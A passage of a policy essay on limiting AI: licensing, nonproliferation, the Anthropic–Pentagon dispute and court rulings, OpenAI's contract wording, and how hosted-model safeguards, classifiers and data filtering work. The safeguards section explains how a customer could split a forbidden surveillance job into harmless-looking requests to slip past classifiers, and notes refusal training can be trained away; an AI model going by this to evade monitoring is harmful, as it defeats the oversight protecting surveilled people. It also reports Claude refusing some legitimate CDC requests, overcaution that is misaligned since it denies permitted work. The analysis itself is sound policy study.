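Much of the harm from the June order fell on allied countries. Their businesses lost Fable in the middle of their work, without notice and usually without any claim to compensation, and their security teams lost a tool for defending networks. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades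 of alliance. If allies respond by paying for their own models or adopting open Chinese ones, more organizations will hold powerful weights, and Washington will control a smaller share of them.

### The case for and against licensing

Licensing would turn such one-off decisions into a regular system. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged a Senate committee to create an agency that would license models above a certain level of ability. Typically, the developer applies before it trains or releases a model and submits the results of safety tests. The agency can approve the model, perhaps with conditions, and can later withdraw the license. The developer can't go ahead without approval, so the government doesn't have to prove that any particular user means harm.

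Critics object that licensing protects the companies that can afford it. Opponents of weaker schemes fear that a government with no power to refuse permission will act too late. One example is the dispute over a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The government would also have had to persuade a court that the danger was imminent, The Next Web reported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejects the terms as far too weak, even as a compromise. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language and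 did not include everything the company wanted.

In the United States, licensing also raises a free-speech objection. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially wary of prior restraint, which means requiring permission before someone may publish. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the source code of encryption software is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A researcher who wants to publish model weights could make a similar argument, and a company could argue that a license to offer a chatbot is a license to speak.

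The free-speech argument is stronger for research papers and code than for weights, because people can read papers and code to learn what the author thinks, but nobody reads a trillion weights for that purpose. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A narrow rule about a model's ability to help build weapons might survive on the same reasoning. A general requirement to get permission before publishing any large model would be much more vulnerable.

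Whether a licensing law survives in court also depends on how officials make decisions under it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film licensing system, holding that a censor must act quickly, go to court to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof. If courts treated AI models like films, a law that let an agency leave applications unanswered would probably fail that test. Anthropic's draft, which requires persuading a judge, would have a better chance. But the same safeguards may make a licensing law too slow for the emergencies that justify it.

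Part of a licensing system has developed without a licensing statute. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, an executive order of June 2026 set up regular government review of frontier models before release. Other leading developers have reportedly let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. The Commerce Department published no criteria for its order to Anthropic. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer not to challenge such decisions, which would leave the courts fewer chances to set limits.

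### Restrict training now, or prepare for the spread?

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same evidence about how quickly these rules weaken. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to preserve their ability to stop training before it is too late. They would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track the production of new chips and prohibit training above a set number of operations. Inspectors would verify that other countries were doing the same. People could keep using existing models, because Barnett does not consider them catastrophically dangerous.

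Speed matters in Barnett's argument because some of the losses would be almost impossible to reverse. A government can repair a weak monitoring system, but it can't recall published weights or make researchers forget a better training method. The plan's hardest requirement, limits on research into more efficient training, follows from this. Without those limits, Barnett thinks, governments could hold AI progress back for only a few months. The limits would be far more intrusive than watching data centers, and in the United States the free-speech objection would be strongest against them.

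Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). As an ability gets cheaper, keeping it from spreading takes ever more control over ordinary computers and the people who use them. Toner would instead treat the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer" in which to strengthen society's defenses. Under this approach, a restriction that lasts only a year succeeds if those defenses are strengthened enough in that time.

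Kaplan's disclosure raises doubts about both plans. backslashN worried that it undermines agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips, including a proposal called Plan A that would make better training methods public because only monitored data centers could exploit them. A commenter who replied on the forum was less worried, reasoning that if Fable took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods cut that to a third, a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it, which is too much for a small hidden cluster. Those numbers are guesses. If backslashN's more pessimistic view is right, Toner's buffers are also shorter.

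Toner's approach is more convincing where defenders can act within the buffer. Software companies can write and distribute a fix in days or weeks, so even the two months between Mythos and Fable had some value. Biological defenses take much longer. Companies that make DNA to order can start screening their customers fairly soon, but better ventilation in public buildings would take many years. If a model could help an ordinary laboratory make a pandemic virus, a 15-month delay would only be long enough to start building these defenses, and Barnett's case for preventing the training would be much stronger.

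## Have legal and contractual limits on the use of AI held?

Limits on how governments and companies may use AI have mostly not held once someone powerful wanted them removed. President Trump rescinded the main American policy on AI in national security after about twenty months, and Google and OpenAI rewrote their own rules on military work. When Anthropic refused to remove two limits from its terms, the Pentagon moved to exclude it as a supplier. Statutes seem more durable, but the EU's ban on live facial recognition by police has hardly been tested.

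### The case for regulating uses

The computer scientist Andrew Ng compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued in 2024 that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would stop making motors or make them too weak to be useful. On this view, harm depends on how people use a model, so lawmakers should regulate the applications. Ng was opposing a California bill that would have made developers of large models responsible for preventing catastrophic misuse, and the governor later vetoed it.

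Existing law covers many of those applications. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster writes the letters by hand or has a chatbot write them. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" covered AI-generated voices. It later fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million. The ruling came much faster than the fixes to surveillance law, which typically took courts and Congress seven to fifteen years. The 1991 law's broad wording helped, as did the fact that the calls passed through telephone companies, which could trace them.

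Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, objects that enforcing rules on use requires monitoring everyone's use of everything. A rule on uses may apply to every employer, landlord and doctor who buys software with AI in it, rather than just the few developers covered by a rule on models. Colorado passed a law of this kind in 2024, which would have required many businesses that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing to assess their systems for discrimination. After complaints about the burden, the legislature postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect.

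Ball's objection is strong against broad duties like Colorado's and against any rule on what people do with a model at home, but much weaker against a rule for a few large institutions. Enforcing a ban on police use of live facial recognition still requires someone to watch the police, but they already keep records and answer to courts.

### Bans without a monitor

Of the 127 AI prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues counted, 56% specify no way to detect a breach. The rest most often rely on the regulated party to monitor itself. By the study's percentages, only about eight of the 127 identify an outside monitor.

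Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 name no means of detection, a larger share than among conditional bans. Absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints or ordinary policing, whereas conditional bans usually belong to a regulatory system that already has inspectors. A law against murder works without naming a monitor because people notice a death, but someone whom an agency has secretly tracked with an AI system may never find out and so never complain.

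The prohibitions are also concentrated in areas where older law already existed, such as criminal law and online safety. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. This weakens the claim that existing law covers most of the danger, although military law, which the study excluded, may contain rules on weapons.

About half of the prohibitions on uses of AI are binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. The prohibitions on use are also slightly more likely to name a means of detection. Capability rules have the advantage that a regulator can apply them earlier, by testing what a model can do before its release, whereas it can punish misuse only afterwards. Lawmakers have barely used this advantage, since none of the 127 prohibitions sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

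### How easily each kind of limit can be undone

| Source of the limit | Who can undo it | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | EU ban on live facial recognition by police | In force since February 2025 |
| Executive policy | The president | US framework on AI in national security | Rescinded after about 20 months |
| Company policy | The company | Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | Dropped after almost 7 years |
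| Contract | Both sides by agreement, or either by walking away | Anthropic's two limits on military use | Pentagon demanded their removal after about 2 years |

The EU's AI Act bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except to find missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in certain serious crimes. Even then, the country must have passed a law allowing it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours.

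The ban does not apply to national security or the military, and police may still search recorded footage under lighter rules, so a lot depends on what counts as "real-time". In March 2025 Hungary's parliament changed the law to ban the Budapest Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attendance was a petty offence, far less serious than the crimes for which the Act makes exceptions, and civil liberties groups argued that the plan would violate the Act. But the Hungarian system compared still images that police sent to a forensic institute, which left room to argue that it was not real-time. To prevent evasion, the Act also counts use after a short delay as real-time, but it does not say how short the delay must be. The march went ahead in June with a huge crowd, and the police announced that they would not penalize participants, so nobody had a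 fine to challenge.

That is the best-known alleged breach, but it shows little about whether police forces obey the ban. A comparison with Britain weakly suggests that they do. British police, who have no such statute, scanned nearly 4.7 million faces with live facial recognition in 2024. No EU country is known to do this on a similar scale, though few did before the ban either.

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security. It barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, and required a human to stay involved in decisions about using nuclear weapons. Other high-impact uses needed testing and oversight, though an agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these safeguards. President Trump rescinded the framework in June 2026 without needing a vote in Congress.

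Executive policies can last when the agencies they govern are comfortable with them. Executive Order 12333, on intelligence collection abroad, dates from 1981.

**Company policy.** OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words in an update meant to make the policy clearer. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. By June 2025 it had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025, citing global competition over AI.

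Google could have abandoned its pledge at any time in those seven years, just as a president can rescind a policy at any time. How easily someone can undo a limit seems to matter only once they want to, and military demand for AI was much lower in 2018. Competition adds to the pressure to drop limits. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, notes that seven leading companies promised the White House in 2023 to test powerful models before release, and that most had quietly retreated by 2025. Anthropic also weakened its safety policy. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

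### Anthropic's two limits

A contract should be harder to undo than a company policy, because neither side can change it alone. The main test of this so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The fullest account of the facts is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

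American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. For about two years the government did not treat these prohibitions as an obstacle. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

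Nobody outside the government knows whether the military obeyed the two limits during that time. The limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy in a memorandum that required every contract for AI services to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) reports that the memorandum also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The agency that buys for civilian departments has since drafted a similar clause.

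Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

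Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The military reportedly went on using Claude in its operations in Iran. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the main justification for the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

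### Two courts and two definitions

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The older, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling covered the designation under that statute, Hegseth's order to contractors and the agencies' compliance with Trump's ban.

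The other statute, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work. In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good. But Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon will always need new versions. The majority also disagreed with Lin about the motive, concluding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

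Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", which suggested to her that it covers deceptive and subversive acts. A company that openly enforces a contractual restriction is not being deceptive or subversive. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the law better, though the words "any person" give the majority a real textual argument.

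The two courts also saw the technical risk differently. Lin gave weight to evidence that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it, and so could catch unwanted changes. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers had told her the models were too enormous and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware. Their concern has merit given current testing, but it applies to every company's models, and by the time Lin ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

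The Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the 2018 law. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, weighing financial harm to one company against judges managing military technology during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

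Neither case could restore the two limits; the most Anthropic can win is the right to refuse a contract term without being punished for it. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier, and her order does not require it to use Claude on Anthropic's terms. Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that she also left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are protected speech in their own right.

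The D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens the bargaining position of every other AI company. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and few companies would risk a loss that large over a contract term.

### What OpenAI's wording does

Hours after Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. The terms it disclosed allowed any lawful use and referred to existing law and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Users and employees protested, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had been "rushed". On 2 March he announced new wording. It opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", naming the Fourth Amendment and FISA among them, and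 then states that nobody may "intentionally" use OpenAI's system for "domestic surveillance" of Americans.

The opening phrase might add weight to the ban, or it might limit the ban to surveillance that the law already forbids. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the second reading fits the rest of the agreement better. If that reading is right, the clause adds little to the government's existing duties. Anthropic had wanted a prohibition that applied even where the law allowed the surveillance.

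The word "intentionally" narrows the clause further. If an analyst asked the model to map the contacts of a foreign official visiting Chicago and it returned profiles of thirty Americans, the government could say that the official was the target and the information about Americans was incidental. It already says this about Americans' messages in Section 702 data. Tillipman warns that without a definition of "domestic surveillance" that covers foreseeable results like these, the qualifier may nullify the prohibition. OpenAI also published a sentence that closes an important gap by extending the limit to personal data the government buys, but that sentence applies only to "deliberate" tracking.

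The Pentagon initially decides what these terms mean. The Justice Department had the same freedom to interpret the first federal wiretap ban, and the FBI kept tapping telephones. OpenAI says its agreement refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", which might stop the Pentagon from loosening the terms by rewriting its own policy on autonomous weapons. But a law can be interpreted in different ways even if its text is fixed, and the public cannot check how this provision works because OpenAI has not published the whole agreement.

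If OpenAI thought the Pentagon had broken the terms, it would have few ways to respond. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company generally has to keep working during a dispute and claim compensation later. The Pentagon's AI deals appear from press reports to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard procurement rules and give the company only the dispute procedures it negotiated. Compensation would also be a poor remedy, since OpenAI loses very little when the government spies on someone else. The people under surveillance would rarely know about it and are not parties to the contract, so they would probably struggle to sue under it.

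OpenAI could end the agreement only after the misuse had happened, and perhaps not even then. The *Washington Post* reported that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards that could block a forbidden use, but in his memorandum, Hegseth treats such safeguards as obstacles too.

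One of OpenAI's terms is easier to check because it depends on who has access, not on whether a particular search was intentional surveillance. OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The two sides could still sign such an agreement without telling the public.

### Should a vendor set limits on the military?

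Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In his view, the president and the public decide how the armed forces fight, and a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses takes part of that decision from them. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, adds that such control creates uncertainty during operations. The D.C. Circuit majority shared this fear, describing the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

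This worry has some basis. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No commander could accept that during an operation.

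But the argument proves less than Hegseth wanted, because a company that declines to sell for one purpose is limiting its own product. If the restriction makes that product unsuitable, the Pentagon can buy a different one, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. He had also said publicly that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". A company's refusal becomes something like a veto only when the government depends on its product and has no substitute, which is a reason to have several suppliers.

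A better criticism is that the limits were vague. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supports Anthropic's lawsuit but notes that "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law. Cameras outside the Pentagon that compare every visitor's face with pictures of known terrorists and a database of disease cases could both qualify as mass surveillance. Since the Pentagon had already accepted a limit to lawful uses, Anthropic's ban must have covered some lawful surveillance, but the company had not said publicly which kinds.

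Wittes suggests limiting the ban to the covert collection of bulk data on Americans without a warrant or similar process, whether or not the law allows it. He would not restrict the analysis of data that the government already has. His definition is clearer than Anthropic's, but it would miss much of what AI changes. The government already holds enormous amounts of data on Americans, and until now has lacked the staff to go through it. The ban would not cover a model that only builds profiles from bought location records.

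Gantt agrees with both of Anthropic's limits but thinks a company should not set them, because nobody elected its board and a new chief executive or impatient shareholders could abandon the limits without asking the public. Gantt also argues that private limits reduce the pressure for public ones. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms, no legislator would have held a hearing, and voters would have learned less about what the administration wanted to do with AI.

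The limits were in place for about two years without prompting much debate, which fits the argument that a private limit can delay legislation while it works. But when the dispute became public, it drew far more attention to military AI than Congress had previously given the subject, so the failure of a private limit may help to start legislation. Giving up private limits would make sense only if Congress were likely to act soon. Its record on surveillance law suggests that it is not, since it has left the 1986 rule on old emails uncorrected for forty years.

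### Putting the limits into statute

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026, a few weeks after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The bill would bar the Defense Department from using AI for domestic mass surveillance, letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorization, or using AI to launch a nuclear weapon. The first two prohibitions closely match Anthropic's limits. In late June, Gantt wrote that the most consequential limits on the government's use of AI were still in one company's contract terms and not in any statute. The annual defense bill, the usual route for such provisions, was still pending in early December.

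A statute would solve several of the problems with contracts. It would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, so switching to a willing competitor would not remove the limit. A later administration would need Congress to repeal it. A statute would also address Hegseth's complaint, because elected representatives would make the decision.

A statutory ban would not solve the problem of definition. If Congress banned "mass surveillance" without defining it, government lawyers would interpret the words in secret, as they did with the first wiretap ban. A useful statute would have to state whether the ban covers analysis as well as collection, and what happens when a search about foreigners returns information about Americans. It would also need an outside monitor with access to classified systems, which Anthropic never had.

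LawAI, a legal research institute, proposes a stronger design, a default ban that Congress would lift for one system at a time. Each exception would require an ordinary law, so the design avoids the kind of congressional veto over executive decisions that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. The EU's rule on live facial recognition is similar, because police can use its exceptions only where their own country has legislated for them.

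Under Slotkin's bill, a use that nobody thought to forbid stays legal until Congress acts. The main attraction of LawAI's plan is that a use within the listed categories stays illegal until Congress approves it, so an agency that wants it has to explain it and win the votes in Congress. Section 702's expiry dates have forced the intelligence agencies to bargain in this way, and several limits on FBI searches became law as a result.

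LawAI's plan, which is still a proposal, would cause delays. Congress can take months to pass an uncontroversial bill, and a military that needed a new system in a war would be tempted to start using it without permission, as President Bush did with wiretapping in 2001. The categories would also have to be narrow enough for Congress to review each request properly. If they included every AI tool that handled Americans' data, there would be hundreds of requests, and members would probably approve them in bulk. An agency could also avoid asking for approval by describing a new system as an update to an old one, so someone outside the agency would have to check.

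## Can an AI system enforce limits on its own use?

An AI system can enforce some limits on its own use, but mostly while its developer runs it and wants the limits to hold. A wiretap picks up whatever passes along the line, no matter who installed it or why, but a developer can train an AI model to refuse certain requests. If the developer hosts the model on its own computers, it can also monitor what customers do. Most of these safeguards disappear when customers run the model themselves, and the Pentagon has pressed companies to loosen the others.

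### One request through a hosted model

Suppose a customer has bought a list of phone locations from a protest and asks a hosted model to match them to home addresses. The developer's terms forbid this. The request would typically go through seven steps:

1. The developer checks the customer's identity at sign-up. An ordinary account may need only an email address and a payment card.
2. A classifier, which is a smaller model that sorts text into categories, estimates how likely the request is to break the rules. If the score is too high, the system blocks the request or passes it to a weaker model, as Anthropic's system did with some requests to Fable.
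3. The main model may refuse. Developers train for this by giving the model examples of forbidden requests along with the refusals they want.
4. Another classifier checks the answer and can cut it off partway. This catches some requests that looked harmless.
5. The system logs the request and the answer, usually for a limited time.
6. Reviewers look at conversations that the classifiers flagged, and software searches for suspicious patterns across many conversations.
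7. The developer warns the customer, suspends the account or closes it.

A careful customer could split up the job. They might ask for help cleaning a spreadsheet, then for a program that converts coordinates into addresses, and run that program on another computer. Each request looks ordinary, so the classifiers and the model's training would probably not block either one. Someone reviewing the logs might connect the requests, but only if they came from one account.

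Errors also add up on a large system. The Pentagon's general AI platform has 3 million users, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Suppose each user makes ten requests a day, and 30 of those 30 million requests break a rule. A classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags one legitimate request in a thousand would find 27 violations, mixed in with about 30,000 false alarms. If each alarm took five minutes to review, a day's alarms would keep more than 300 reviewers busy full-time. The developer could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more violations. The developer could also have another model review the alarms first, but that model would make mistakes too.

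This kind of enforcement also reduces customers' privacy. To stop customers from spying on other people, the developer has to monitor the customers' own requests, which may include medical questions and business secrets. The logs become another database that the police can demand and hackers can steal. Deleting them quickly reduces that risk but leaves reviewers with fewer records to compare.

### When the customer runs the model

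| Safeguard | Developer hosts the model | Model runs on the customer's network | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Developer does it | Customer does it | None |
| Screening of requests and answers | Developer controls it | Customer can usually change it | User can remove it |
| Refusal training | Works | Works | User can train it away |
| Logging and review | Developer does it | Customer does it, if anyone does | None |
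| Withdrawal of access | Takes effect quickly | Developer can only withhold new versions | Impossible |
| Knowledge left out of training | Works | Works | Mostly works |

Anthropic was close to the middle position at the Pentagon, so its two contractual limits depended on the Pentagon's word.

Refusal training still works after a model is moved to a customer's network, because its effects are stored in the weights. It changes how the model responds but removes little of what the model has learned. Someone who controls the weights can undo it with a fairly small amount of further training. A contract can forbid the customer to do that, but then the use rule again depends on trusting the customer, or on a court that learns of the breach afterwards.

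Safeguards that the customer runs can help. The FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell sharply after it changed its search software. But Justice Department lawyers and a court were reviewing those searches. Someone who downloads a model to a home computer has no such overseer, so a limit on how they use it works much like any other criminal law. It may deter them, and it lets the state punish them if it discovers a violation.

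### Leaving knowledge out of a model

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This turns a use restriction into a capability restriction. A model that refuses to explain how to make a virus more infectious still contains that knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on biology that has both medical and harmful uses. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from the full dataset and the others from filtered versions.

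The researchers' filter began with a list of keywords that another AI model had drawn from 24,453 biology documents. It kept any document with fewer than two of these keywords, which was about 92% of the main training data. The stricter version removed the rest. The looser version did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase it used a classifier to find and keep harmless documents, which cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

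Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the targeted biology. The researchers found it far harder to train this knowledge back into them than into models with safeguards added after training. Filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading.

That is a very good result for so little computing, but those tests don't measure everything a model can lose from filtering. A keyword filter removes a lot of legitimate science, and a vaccine researcher might find the resulting model much less helpful. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could change a model in ways that standard tests miss. Their models were also small and weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless facts, so the study does not show whether filtering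 would stop a capable model from helping with a real weapon.

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When the researchers included a relevant passage with the question, the filtered models answered well. This is a serious weakness in a model that can search the web, but a hosting company could take advantage of it by offering everyone the filtered model and letting only approved laboratories connect it to a database of the missing material.

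Filtering training data seems to work well for removing specific facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has worked less well against general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abusive text. Some researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs exposure to bad behavior to learn to avoid it.

Filtering training data can do very little to prevent surveillance. Matching people across location records takes the same skills as matching invoices to payments, so there is no small set of documents to remove. An agency also supplies the sensitive information from its own databases when it questions the model. Lawmakers could therefore turn a ban on helping to build biological weapons partly into a limit on what models know, but a ban on mass surveillance would have to remain a restriction on use.

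### OpenAI's safeguards at the Pentagon

The best-known attempt to enforce limits on military use by technical means is OpenAI's agreement of February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several safeguards beyond the contract's wording. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers that screen their use, and it does not supply versions without safety training. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says these safeguards let it verify for itself that nobody crosses its limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

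On paper, this is considerably stronger than what Anthropic had. Tillipman criticizes the contract's wording but thinks the technical safeguards may be the deal's most meaningful protection, because they could block a forbidden use as it happens, while a contract dispute might take years.

A classifier can recognize a topic much more easily than a legal violation. If an analyst asks for a map of an American's contacts, the request may be illegal, or a judge may have approved it, and the text of the request doesn't show which. OpenAI's contract forbids "intentional" domestic surveillance, but the text doesn't show the analyst's intention either. A telephone company can ask to see the court order. OpenAI could in principle require the analyst to attach one, but it has not said that it does.

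The cloud requirement also prevents less than OpenAI suggests. The company argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself, which the agreement rules out. A drone that has lost its radio link would need one, but a connected drone could take instructions from a model in a data center. A model that only proposes targets doesn't need to be near the weapon either. Claude reportedly proposed targets in the Iran campaign through another company's software.

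It is also uncertain how independent the cleared staff would be. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They cover separate 2025 agreements by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to build military prototypes. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of data at Cambridge, told Biddle that company engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon. Engineers that close to the work are well placed to notice misuse, but their job is to make the system useful to the military, and secrecy rules limit whom they can tell.

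Outsiders can't check most of this. OpenAI says the contract excludes intelligence agencies such as the NSA, but Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe it. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but OpenAI could answer him by publishing the clause.

### Who wins when a safeguard blocks a lawful request?

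OpenAI's agreement allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards. If a classifier blocks a lawful request, the Pentagon can cite the first term and OpenAI the second. Tillipman identified this conflict in March, and nothing OpenAI has published resolves it. The Pentagon's January memorandum treats vendors' safeguards as obstacles, which suggests the Pentagon would put lawful use first.

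OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does not seem to expect to win such a dispute. He told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", and predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted. In that case, the safeguards would last only as long as OpenAI's models were much better than the alternatives.

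The Pentagon had already asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The phrase appears in an amendment to the company's 2025 contract, released in The Intercept's lawsuit and described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle 2026). OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. However, The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and a government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew that statement hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI agreed to the wording.

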